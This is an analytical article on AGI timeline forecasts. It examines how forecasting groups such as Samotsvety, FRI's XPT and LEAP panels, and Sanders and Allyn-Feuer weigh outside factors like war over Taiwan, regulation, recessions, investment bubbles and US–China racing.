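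| Meaning of "20% more likely" | AGI by 2030 without trouble | Lowest coherent chance of trouble | AGI by 2030 with trouble, if t = 25% | The same, if t = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth above the overall forecast | 37% | 17% | 12% | 17% |
| 20 points above the overall forecast | 51% | 39% | Incoherent | Incoherent |
| A fifth above the forecast with trouble | 32–33% | None | 27% | 27% |

Samotsvety didn't publish its own probability of trouble over Taiwan, only a link to a search for other people's forecasts. The 25% in the table is the median forecast of people sceptical of AI risk, and the 30% is the median forecast of people concerned about it. Both come from a question about China and Taiwan by 2030 in an FRI project that took place a few months later, in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The forecasters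 spent only about ten minutes on the question, and it may not cover exactly the same events as Samotsvety's footnote.

Both figures are well above one in six and well below 39%, so the reading in percentage points works only if Samotsvety thought trouble was much more likely than these forecasters did. The weakest reading is coherent but hard to square with "depends significantly", since trouble would lower the forecast only from about 32% to 27%. That leaves the first reading, on which trouble over Taiwan would cut the chance of AGI by 2030 from 37% to 12–17%.

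The timing of the trouble also matters, because a blockade that began in late 2029 could hardly affect whether AGI arrived by 2030. The relevant chance of trouble is therefore probably lower than the chance for the whole period. If that chance were 20%, the chance of AGI given trouble would be only 6%. The footnote would then imply that an early crisis over Taiwan would almost rule out AGI by 2030, which is a much stronger claim than its wording suggests. The forecasters may well have written "roughly 20%" without doing this algebra.

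On average, Samotsvety's members expected the chance of AGI to reach 10% in 2026. A 12% chance by 2030 is about what they would otherwise have expected by 2026 or 2027, so trouble over Taiwan would amount to a delay of roughly three or four years. This is a net figure, because any members who thought a crisis would also push governments to spend more on AI would have included that in their estimates.

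The group says its track record comes mostly from questions that resolve within 12 months. Like the superforecasters' record, it is better evidence of how well the group estimates the chance of a blockade than of how well it estimates a blockade's effect on AI research.

### The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report

Most of the Samotsvety forecasters had read or skimmed a report by Open Philanthropy researcher Joe Carlsmith that divides the case for an AI catastrophe into six premises. Open Philanthropy contracted Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, for $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and forecast the arrival of AGI.

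*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares superforecasters' answers with Carlsmith's own. The only premise about timing is the first, that by 2070 it will be feasible to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can make plans and understand their own situation well enough to carry them out. Carlsmith had given this premise 65%. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and by May 2023 their median was 80%.

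Carlsmith's article gives the superforecasters' probabilities but not their reasons for expecting feasible systems sooner or later, so it adds no mentions to the count. The same exercise produced a median of 40% for AGI by 2070, half the figure for feasible advanced systems. Carlsmith notes that the two thresholds are defined differently but isn't sure that this justifies such a large gap.

Outside factors could explain part of it. A ban by every government, or the public's refusal to accept these systems, could prevent AGI without making the premise false, because building them might still be feasible. A war that made advanced chips scarce for decades could both prevent AGI and make the premise false. The superforecasters also gave a 90% chance that, if the systems were feasible, there would be strong incentives to build them. Multiplying this by their probability of feasibility gives a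 72% chance that both conditions will be met by 2070. If AGI is still less likely than not, regulation or something else may hold it back, the AGI question may have set a higher bar, or the answers may be inconsistent, as some were in FRI's survey after the XPT.

Carlsmith also says that much of the skill in forecasting may lie in how much weight people give each consideration, which they may find hard to put into words. Any count of reasons leaves out these weights. It would treat Samotsvety's mention of a war over Taiwan the same as a passing phrase in an XPT rationale, yet on the most plausible reading of the footnote, the war would cut the chance of AGI by 2030 by more than half.

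### FRI's argument between sceptics and the concerned

The FRI project that produced the Taiwan forecasts was an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were experts concerned about AI risk, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. The project lasted eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 25%.

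The sceptics and the concerned group hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. FRI's summary of the project lists the long gap the sceptics expect between powerful AI and AI dominance as a question for further research.

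The participants gave mostly technical reasons for expecting AI earlier or later. One sceptic thought AGI was much harder to build than experts believed. Another doubted that progress on current models would lead to general intelligence. One participant in the concerned group pointed to very rapid recent progress, driven partly by greater efficiency and partly by higher spending, which is again ordinary investment.

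Rosenberg and colleagues quote one clear mention of a delaying factor. A concerned participant lowered their risk forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, which they thought made coordination, and a slowdown or stop in AI capabilities research, more likely. The forecast was about catastrophe, but stopping that research would also delay AGI, so this counts as a deliberate slowdown. Another concerned participant expected the EU and US to adopt regulation that reduced the risk, but didn't say it would slow AI down, so that reason doesn't count as a delaying factor.

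A concerned participant thought that access to the best AI models could become a strategic advantage, which would make global coordination on safety harder. This was the closest thing to a mention of racing, but it's doubtful that it counts, because the participant was explaining why countries might fail to cooperate and didn't say that their rivalry would bring AGI sooner.

These mentions are probably only a small part of what the participants wrote over eight weeks. They also aren't independent of the XPT, since FRI recruited all the sceptics from that tournament.

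The participants also forecast events that might happen by 2030 and said how each would change their estimate of the risk from AI. Several of these events are outside factors. The table gives group medians for three of them.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | AI risk if it happens, concerned | AI risk if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International agreements enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% |
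| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the first two events as ones in which AI development slows down. Many sceptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, but not before 2100, and a slowdown would make them more confident of that timing. This implies one mention each of deliberate slowdown and economic downturn, but both are doubtful because they rest on FRI's interpretation of quick forecasts.

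The table also shows why it is hard to infer the effect of a delay from a conditional forecast. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 9% after a six-month pause, but losing six months out of 77 years can't make that much difference. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants treated each event as evidence of what the world would be like in 2030. A world that had enforced a global pause would presumably be better at handling dangerous AI in general. Samotsvety's footnote has the same ambiguity, since a world in which China leaves Taiwan alone might also be more favourable to AI in other ways.

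A war between major powers had the opposite effect, raising the concerned participants' median estimate of the risk by 2100 to 40%. If they had seen war mainly as a cause of delay, they would have had some reason to lower their estimate. They may have expected the warring states to race each other to build AI, or war to end cooperation on safety. FRI didn't collect detailed rationales for these quick forecasts, so the increase doesn't count as a mention of geopolitical racing.

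Trouble over Taiwan mattered a lot to Samotsvety's forecast, but it was among the least informative events in FRI's project. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much participants would learn about AI risk from finding out whether each event had happened. The median sceptic would learn nothing from the Taiwan question. The median concerned participant would learn 0.04% as much from it as from being told whether AI had caused a catastrophe.

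The two groups were answering different questions, but the deadlines probably explain some of this contrast. Samotsvety's average forecast rises by 32 percentage points between 2030 and 2050, or 1.6 points a year, and by only 18 points over the following 50 years. A war that delayed AGI by five years would reduce the chance of AGI by 2030 from 31% to less than 10%, but it would take only about eight points off the chance by 2050 and less than two points off the chance by 2100. A forecaster asked about 2100 could therefore think that a war over Taiwan was quite likely and would set AI back by years, but still see no reason to mention it.

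## Which factors do the panels of 2025 and 2026 name?

Most of the questions that FRI puts to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) concern 2027, 2030 or 2040. Panelists therefore have more reason than people forecasting for 2100 to mention a crash or a law that might set the industry back a few years, and they do mention such setbacks. The XPT teams wrote about wars, laws and catastrophes, while LEAP's panelists write more about an investment bubble, and some expect rivalry between the United States and China to speed AI up.

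### A short survey, answered alone

FRI launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three waves, in which 339 experts completed at least one survey. Of these, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

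FRI chose the experts more carefully than it had for the XPT. It listed people policymakers might consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies, and weighted the answers to match the make-up of those lists. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among those invited. Giving them less weight didn't meaningfully change the forecasts. Weighting can correct an average, but it doesn't help much with a summary of what the experts wrote.

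Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on it, and the median superforecaster spends 90. Experts earn about $167 per survey, and FRI adds prizes for accuracy and for the best rationales. The average expert rationale is 92 words, so a typical expert answer is one paragraph and takes about eight minutes, including the numerical forecast.

XPT participants had months to argue with each other, and their teams collected everyone's points into long lists. In 92 words, a LEAP panelist will probably give only the one or two reasons that matter most to the forecast. So if a panelist doesn't mention war, that is only weak evidence that they didn't think of it. But a factor they do mention probably mattered more to them than a passing phrase in an XPT list did to its author.

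### What "many" and "some" can show

FRI summarises the rationales for each question under a few themes and adds sample quotations. It separates people who gave high forecasts from people who gave low ones, and writes that "many", "several" or "some" of them made a given argument, without giving numbers. Within one question, "many" presumably means more people than "some", but it is hard to infer much more than that.

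It is unclear how many people "many low-forecast respondents" refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, and describes analysing what the experts and superforecasters wrote. Murphy and colleagues describe analysing 1.7 million words, a total that includes the public's answers. The phrase could therefore describe a group drawn from 335 people or from 1,357. Even if it is the smaller number and half of them gave low forecasts, "many" might mean 25 people or 100.

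Forecasters can also give low forecasts for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI progress. When FRI asked what share of US electricity AI would use, low forecasters frequently pointed out that electric cars would raise total consumption, which makes AI's share smaller. Someone could give that reason and still expect AGI in 2030.

The same people answer each wave, so if panelists mention a bubble in three waves, the same 40 people may have raised it each time.

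The count of mentions used for the XPT and Samotsvety can't include LEAP, because each mention has to come from a team or person whose answers can be told apart from everyone else's. LEAP's themes can be counted instead. A theme is one factor that FRI's summary gives in one direction on one question. It might reflect the answers of 100 people, or of a single person whom FRI chose to quote.

### Wave 1: national security as a reason for speed

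In Wave 1, in the summer of 2025, FRI described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of LEAP's panelists would then choose each as the best match for what had happened. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the "rapid" scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose rapid and 28% slow, while the average superforecaster predicted 14% for rapid. These are forecasts of how the panel will vote, not probabilities that the scenarios will happen.

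Panelists gave mostly technical reasons. Those who expected rapid progress cited steady gains from larger models, and some thought AI might start to improve itself. Those who expected slow progress thought that current methods were insufficient or that AI wouldn't become reliable enough. Panelists came closest to a consensus in their scepticism about robots. One roboticist doubted that machines would soon cope with problems such as sensors and communication delays, however good the "brain" became.

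The only outside factor in the summary is an accelerating one. Slow-progress forecasters often pointed to shortages of data, computing power and especially energy. Some rapid-progress forecasters replied that massive investment, driven by corporate competition and national security, could remove these limits. Competition between companies is ordinary business and has no code. National security could belong under geopolitical racing or state mobilization, depending on whether the panelists meant fear of falling behind or government funding for data centres.

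The summary doesn't mention regulation or public hostility as reasons for slow progress, but FRI had largely excluded them. It told panelists to judge what AI could do rather than how widely people used it, and named regulation and social norms as things that might prevent its use. A panelist could still have argued that a law would slow research, though FRI did little to encourage that argument.

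### Wave 2: a bubble or an arms race

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, FRI asked what percentage of US electricity would go to training and running AI. It estimated the figure for 2024 at 1%. The median expert predicted 4% in 2027, 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040.

Many low forecasters argued that data centre construction was a bubble. Companies were spending billions on it to support AI businesses that were losing large amounts of money, and several panelists thought AI would have to prove its economic worth quickly to justify further spending. It's doubtful whether this counts as an economic downturn, because spending would fall as a result of AI itself failing to make enough money. The same doubt applies to a similar argument from XPT team 340.

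Some high forecasters argued the opposite, citing geopolitical racing. They noted that China was also investing heavily in data centres, and one saw a chance of an arms race "mostly determined by who can pump the most electricity into AI". A low forecaster thought the same rivalry might lead American developers to build their data centres abroad, where it could be cheaper and politically easier. That would reduce the US share of the electricity without slowing AI.

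Panelists also described a modest form of state mobilization. One expected AI's electricity use to "skyrocket", partly because executive orders had made it possible to lease federal land for data centres. Another wrote that the US Department of Energy might let companies install small nuclear reactors next to their data centres. In 2022, XPT team 337 had imagined government help for AI as a new Manhattan Project. The leases and permits that panelists described three years later are less dramatic, but a forecaster can take them into account without guessing whether a government will do something extraordinary.

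One high forecaster gave the likely lack of regulation as a reason for faster growth, along with a "race to the bottom" between companies and states. The accelerating factors don't include a code for a lack of regulation. But anyone who stopped expecting regulation to delay AI should have moved their forecast earlier for that reason alone.

### Waves 3 and 4: recessions and valuations

The arguments about money are most explicit in Wave 3 (autumn 2025), which asked about global private investment in AI. The data FRI used count only certain deals and leave out most of what large technology companies spend on their own research and buildings. By that measure, investment was about $130 billion in 2024, and the median expert expected $200 billion in 2027 and $260 billion in 2030.

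Many low forecasters worried that the AI bubble would burst. One cited warnings from Deutsche Bank and the consultancy Bain, and another compared AI to the dot-com bubble of 2000. Their argument is clearly about a downturn, unlike the one about electricity, because they were predicting a crash. Pessimists also often mentioned the wider economy, and one thought the US was heading for a major recession that would help end the bubble.

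Another panelist put a probability on a recession. They counted 14 American recessions since the one that began in 1929 and assumed that recessions arrive at random at a constant average rate. If r is the number of recessions per year and t the number of years, then

chance of at least one recession = 1 − e^(−rt)

The panelist calculated a 33% chance of a recession by the end of 2027 and a 61% chance by the end of 2030. They didn't count the recession that began in 1929 and ended in 1933. The 14 recessions since then fall within 92 years, or about 0.15 a year. At that rate, the chance of a recession in the five and a quarter years from autumn 2025 to the end of 2030 is about 55%. The panelist's slightly higher figures imply a rate of 0.18 a year, perhaps because the panelist left out the years when the economy was already in recession.

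Recessions are common enough that any forecast for 2030 should allow for one, but the panelist (at least in the part that FRI quotes) doesn't estimate how much a recession would reduce investment in AI. A forecaster with a high estimate gave some evidence that the effect might be small, noting that investment had rebounded to $130 billion in 2024 even though interest rates were higher.

The forecasts suggest that the typical expert wasn't very worried about a crash. The median expert gave a 25% chance that investment in 2030 would be $175 billion or less, which is still a third above the 2024 level, so the chance of a fall below the 2024 level would be under 25%. Investment could still crash in 2027 and recover by 2030, but few people can have expected a crash that kept investors away for years.

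One forecaster with a low estimate wrote that policy "may tighten" and that shortages of energy and chips could slow new deployments. "Policy" may mean regulation here, although the forecaster was mostly explaining that some companies would stop counting as "AI" companies.

Forecasters discussed bubbles again in Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some attributed high company valuations and rapid data centre construction to a bubble. Others thought better AI agents would let companies greatly increase revenue without hiring more people, which might justify the valuations.

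The median expert again expected growth, with the capacity of very large data centres rising from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, and the leading AI companies' value per employee rising by about 40%, to $20 million. A forecaster could also believe there is a bubble without expecting a delay. If share prices fell by half, the data centres would still exist, and AGI would come later only if companies then trained fewer or smaller models.

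The table lists the outside factors that FRI's summaries and quotations give on these questions.

| Question | Factor | Direction | Who gave it | Clear or doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1, AI progress to 2030 | National security driving investment | Acceleration | Some rapid-progress forecasters | Clear |
| Wave 2, electricity | Rivalry with China, arms race | Acceleration | Some high forecasters | Clear |
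| Wave 2, electricity | Federal land for data centres | Acceleration | One quoted panelist | Clear |
| Wave 2, electricity | Bubble | Delay | Many low forecasters | Doubtful |
| Wave 3, investment | Bubble bursting | Delay | Many low forecasters | Clear |
| Wave 3, investment | Recession | Delay | Pessimists, "often" | Clear |
| Wave 3, investment | Tighter policy | Delay | One quoted panelist | Doubtful |
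| Wave 4, valuations and data centres | Bubble | Delay | Some forecasters | Doubtful |

The panels of 2025 and 2026 name three clear accelerations and two clear delays, or five delays if the doubtful ones are counted. The XPT extracts had three accelerations and seven clear delays. But more of the recent panelists seem to have cited the delays than the accelerations. FRI reports that "many" panelists in two waves cited the bubble, a delay, but never says that more than "some" cited the race with China, an acceleration.

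The table includes no wars, and nobody quoted on these questions mentions an invasion of Taiwan, which mattered a lot to Samotsvety in January 2023. The choice of questions may explain this more than the panelists' opinions do. The table doesn't cover the wave on security and geopolitics, one of three that FRI ran between Wave 4 and Wave 8, where such arguments are more likely to appear.

### Regulation and backlash as barriers to adoption

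LEAP panelists do mention regulation and public hostility in their rationales, mostly as obstacles to using AI. In Wave 2, panelists suggested what might hold back adoption, and FRI turned their suggestions into a list of nine barriers. In Wave 3, FRI asked what share of the expert panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each barrier had significantly slowed adoption relative to popular expectations in 2025.

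| Barrier | Share expected to agree (median expert) |
|---|---|
| Unreliable AI; difficulty of integrating AI into organisations | 40% |
| Restrictive regulations; cultural resistance; poor data | 30–35% |
| Cost; lack of skills; too few uses; social-cultural anomie | 20–25% |

"Cultural resistance" covers fear of job losses and a preference for dealing with humans. FRI uses "social-cultural anomie" to mean a backlash against the damage AI might do to the environment, mental health and people's ability to think. Two of the nine barriers are therefore forms of public backlash, which has only one clear mention in the XPT extracts.

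These are the only percentages that LEAP's first three waves provide for regulation and backlash. They are forecasts of how the panel will later vote on what happened, so they don't show how many panelists currently regard regulation as a serious problem. The forecasts varied widely, with a quarter of the experts expecting at most 20% of the panel to blame regulation and another quarter expecting at least 60% to do so.

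More importantly for AGI, the question was about society's use of AI, and FRI's background note excluded the use of AI to develop more advanced systems. Slower adoption would slow that development only if it left less money for research, and none of the panelists FRI quotes argued that it would.

On the question about self-driving taxis, forecasters who gave low estimates expected rules that differ from state to state and resistance from unions. One predicted that ride-share drivers "aren't going to go down without a fight". These local barriers could slow the taxis in Boston or Chicago without affecting the date of AGI.

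Some panelists thought that international competition would prevent regulation. They believed that governments had little interest in new rules, and that the US and China would both probably leave their companies free to compete. Competition can therefore speed up AI by removing a source of delay. A tally that lists competition and regulation separately misses this connection, and a forecaster who believes in it may write only that regulation is unlikely.

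### Wave 8: when will AGI arrive?

FRI asked the panel directly about AGI in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters gave similar figures, 80% and 2047.

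Since all these years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, they are earlier than the dates at which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. To get an overall probability, multiply the two parts:

chance of AGI by a given year = chance before 2100 × chance by that year if it comes before 2100

For the median expert, this gives

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%;
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%;
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%.

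The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximations, because multiplying two medians may not give the median of the panelists' individual products. The estimate of 40% by 2050 falls between the 20.5% that XPT superforecasters gave in 2022 and the 63% that Samotsvety gave in 2023, though all three used different definitions.

The Forecasting Research Institute words its Wave 8 definition of AGI in two ways. In the main text, AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. A footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

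The footnote is stricter in one respect, because it requires beating the best human rather than someone in the top tenth. But it sets no limit on cost, and a system could meet it while failing completely in a few occupations. Panelists probably used the main text's version, because it appears with the forecasts, and the footnote looks like a loose summary.

Outside factors can delay AGI in more ways under the longer definition. A system has to be commercially available, so a company might build one that met every other requirement and still not have AGI if a government forbade its sale. The definition also limits the system's cost, so XPT team 336's point about Taiwan and chip prices bears more directly on the date of AGI. If a war made chips so scarce that running the system cost ten times as much as hiring people, AGI wouldn't exist until the price came down. The panelists decide by vote,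 so a technical achievement might not count until most of them had accepted it.

In the same wave, FRI asked the panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the wave doesn't include the answers.

Wave 8 also repeated a question from Wave 1, which gave FRI its first chance to see whether the same people had changed their minds. The question was how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers barely changed, but about 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

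Technical progress is an obvious possible cause of the shift, though the shift alone doesn't establish that. FRI also asked about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. In April, the best system could complete tasks of an hour and a half with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had reached three hours and six minutes.

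The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2030 but put AGI in 2050. The dates alone don't explain the twenty-year gap. Panelists may have expected a recession, a war or a law to delay AGI, or they may have thought that most jobs are harder to automate than programming, or that the cost would take decades to fall.

### Wave 9: will a government stop a release?

A month later, FRI asked about a specific form of regulation in Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The superforecasters also gave 50% by 2030.

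The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises why some forecasters expected an early government restriction on AI and others expected a later one. Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They thought the first restriction might come through Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which gives the EU powers that take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later date argued that governments don't need to act if companies hold back voluntarily, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not whether a company may release it.

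The forecast depends on a narrow definition of a restriction. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. FRI decided that this didn't count as a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

A 50% chance of regulation does not imply a 50% chance that AGI is delayed, because a government might hold up one model for three months while its developer used it internally to build the next. The restriction would directly affect the date of AGI, as LEAP defines it, only if that model was the one that would otherwise have qualified. It could also affect the date indirectly by reducing the developer's income or making other companies more cautious. The reasons FRI reports are about whether and when governments will act, so regulation is at most a doubtful addition to the factors that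 could delay AGI.

Panelists connected regulation with disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Some panelists expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules before a much larger catastrophe could happen. Those rules might slow AI development, or they might only make it safer.

LEAP's published analyses contain almost nothing about shocks that could speed up AGI. The nearest example is in Wave 2, where a few panelists said that medicines discovered with AI might reach patients sooner because regulators can issue emergency authorisations in a crisis, which are much faster than normal approval. LEAP's summaries contain no clear example of a panelist suggesting that a pandemic or a war would lead companies or governments to spend more on AI itself.

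### Experts on digital minds

In another 2025 survey, *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked a different group of experts when computer systems capable of subjective experience might exist. Respondents said that a race between the US and China and actions by the US federal government shortened their timelines.

The race with China fits the code for geopolitical racing. Federal actions are harder to classify. They could mean public money for AI, which would be state mobilization, or the removal of rules, which has no code. Both are doubtful as reasons to expect AGI sooner, because a system might match people at intellectual work without experiencing anything, and so without being a digital mind. But a race with China would presumably bring digital minds sooner by speeding up AI in general, and a respondent who believed that would also have reason to expect AGI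 sooner.

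## How large are the effects when forecasters put numbers on them?

LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that a government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030, but that figure alone doesn't show how much a restriction would delay AGI. To measure an outside event's effect, a forecaster needs both the probability of the event and the change in the AGI forecast if it happens. A law has little effect on the forecast if it would delay AGI by ten years but has a 1% chance of passing, or if it is certain to pass but would delay AGI by only a week.

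Few forecasters have published both the chance of an event, such as a law or a war, and how far it would shift their AGI date. Most give only the chance, or shift their date by a year or two without saying how much each cause contributed.

### Ten steps to 2043

Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer made the most explicit attempt to quantify these effects in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which they entered in Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They call this "transformative AGI" and point out that it is a much higher bar than an expensive superhuman system or a cheap one with uneven abilities. They listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043 and gave each a probability.

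| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Companies develop cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
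| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the technical and industrial steps separately from the outside factors gives

- first five steps: 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 = 1.06%;
- last five steps: 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 37.7%;
- all ten: 1.06% × 37.7% = 0.4%.

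The five outside factors (war, regulation, pandemics, depression and AI-caused delay) therefore cut the forecast by a factor of about 2.7, while the other five steps cut it by a factor of 94. Getting from 100% to 0.4% takes about eight halvings. The outside factors together account for fewer than 1.5 of these, and the step about running costs alone accounts for about 2.6. Without the outside factors, the forecast would have been 1.06%, just above the "<1%" in the paper's title.

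Three of the steps fit the codes used for the XPT: regulation, war and depression. Together they leave 47% (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.95) of whatever chance the technical steps allow. Public backlash has no step of its own, though it could presumably lead to regulation.

The cut of more than half would matter a great deal to someone more optimistic about the technology. Even if transformative AGI by 2043 were technically certain, the paper's figures for outside factors would reduce the forecast to 38%. But it would be a mistake to apply those figures to a different forecast. The probabilities can be multiplied only if "derail" means that an event delays transformative AGI past 2043, and a five-year delay does that only if the technology would otherwise have been ready after 2038. Someone who expects it to be ready in 2030 should think that most wars and recessions would leave plenty of time to catch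 up.

The paper's 41% forecast for transformative AGI by 2100 supports this reading. If outside factors cut that forecast 2.7-fold as well, the chance without them would be 0.41 / 0.377, or an impossible 109%. The forecast must therefore assume that the world would recover from many of the events that would delay AGI past 2043. When a reader asked about 2053, Sanders gave a quick guess of 3%, partly because ten more years would allow time to "recover from rare setbacks".

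On the most plausible reading of Samotsvety's footnote about Taiwan, the risk of trouble there took about 17% off the chance of AGI by 2030. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer took off 30% for war, but over 20 years. If that risk were the same every year, the chance of avoiding derailment over the seven years to 2030 would be 0.70 to the power of 7/20, or 88%, a cut of 12%. On this rough comparison, the two estimates are quite close, though these forecasters agree on little else.

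### Room for delay, but hardly any for acceleration

All five outside steps have the form "X doesn't derail progress", so each can only lower the forecast or leave it alone. A war that led governments to pour money into AI would have no effect on the war step, which would simply stay at 100% for that possibility. To let the same war speed AI up, the authors would have needed a different calculation:

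chance of AGI = chance of war × chance of AGI if there is war + chance of no war × chance of AGI if there is none

In this version, the chance of AGI could be higher with a war than without one.

An acceleration could still raise the probabilities of the first five steps. For example, a state programme to build chip factories and power stations should raise the 46% for production. That figure already includes some growth driven by AI itself, because the authors estimated how fast production would grow if the earlier steps had succeeded. They didn't expect this effect to be enormous. In a comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, one of them argued that only the predecessors of an early AGI could help build the hardware it needed. Experience with such systems so far made the author more confident that there would be no "insane productivity explosion" in the construction of factories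 and power plants.

The ten steps give each delay its own percentage, but they include the effect of a government push in a figure about chips and electricity rather than estimating it separately.

### The objection to multiplying

Multiplying ten probabilities is likely to give a small number. One commenter on the *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* forum post called the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required too many things to be true at once. Very good algorithms could make up for mediocre chips, or the other way round, so AI doesn't need to reach a fixed standard in every area. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers will be above its average by multiplying 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, which gives about 3%. The right answer is 50%, because a high number can offset a low one.

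One of the authors replied that each figure they multiplied was the chance of a step given that the previous ones had succeeded, and that for some steps the unconditional chance was far lower. The same defence appears in the paper under the heading "Is our framework a trick?". The paper assumes, for example, that a world on course for transformative AGI builds factories much faster than today's world but also has a higher risk of war and regulation.

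This reply deals with one possible error, that the five outside figures were unconditional. If they were, the chance of avoiding all five derailments would be only 15% if none occurred together (100% − (30% + 10% + 30% + 10% + 5%)). It would be 70% if they overlapped as much as possible, with every pandemic and depression arriving during a war that also brought regulation. The product of 38% would be little more than a guess between those limits. With properly conditional figures, 38% is exactly right, provided that the forecasters can judge the chance of a depression in a world that has already avoided war, regulation and a pandemic, which is hard to do by intuition.

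The reply is less convincing on whether success in one area can offset failure in another. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right overall probability only if every route to AGI passes through all ten steps. The commenter conceded that the section on computing costs discusses much more efficient algorithms, but still couldn't see what the earlier 60% and 40% were for. The outside factors have the same problem. A breakthrough that brings AGI forward by six years can more than offset a war that delays it by four, yet the war step allows only a yes or no answer.

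The commenter also doubted that this kind of method would have done well on historical examples, and asked about the authors' record in forecasting technology. The author who replied attributed that record mostly to common sense, time invested and luck, and advised against giving it too much weight. The author also wrote that the component forecasts were "quite uncertain" and that this uncertainty led to the small product. But being unsure about a step usually means moving its probability towards 50%, and ten steps at 50% multiply to about 0.1%. A forecaster who knew almost nothing would therefore be more confident than Sanders and Allyn-Feuer that AGI was far off. This is a good reason to consider their estimates for war and regulation individually and to be much more careful with the total.

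### How likely did a 2023 workshop think regulation was?

In 2023, the online forecasting platform Metaculus held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways with the Future of Life Institute. The institute was behind an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists took part, but only five or six answered each question on average, so one person's absence could easily have changed the medians.

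They considered most restrictions unlikely. The medians were

- 15% for limits on computing capacity by 2027;
- 15% for compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026;
- 7% for compulsory firmware that tracks how people use AI chips by 2028;
- 16% for a treaty by 2030 in which the United States and China agree to mutual transparency about large training runs.

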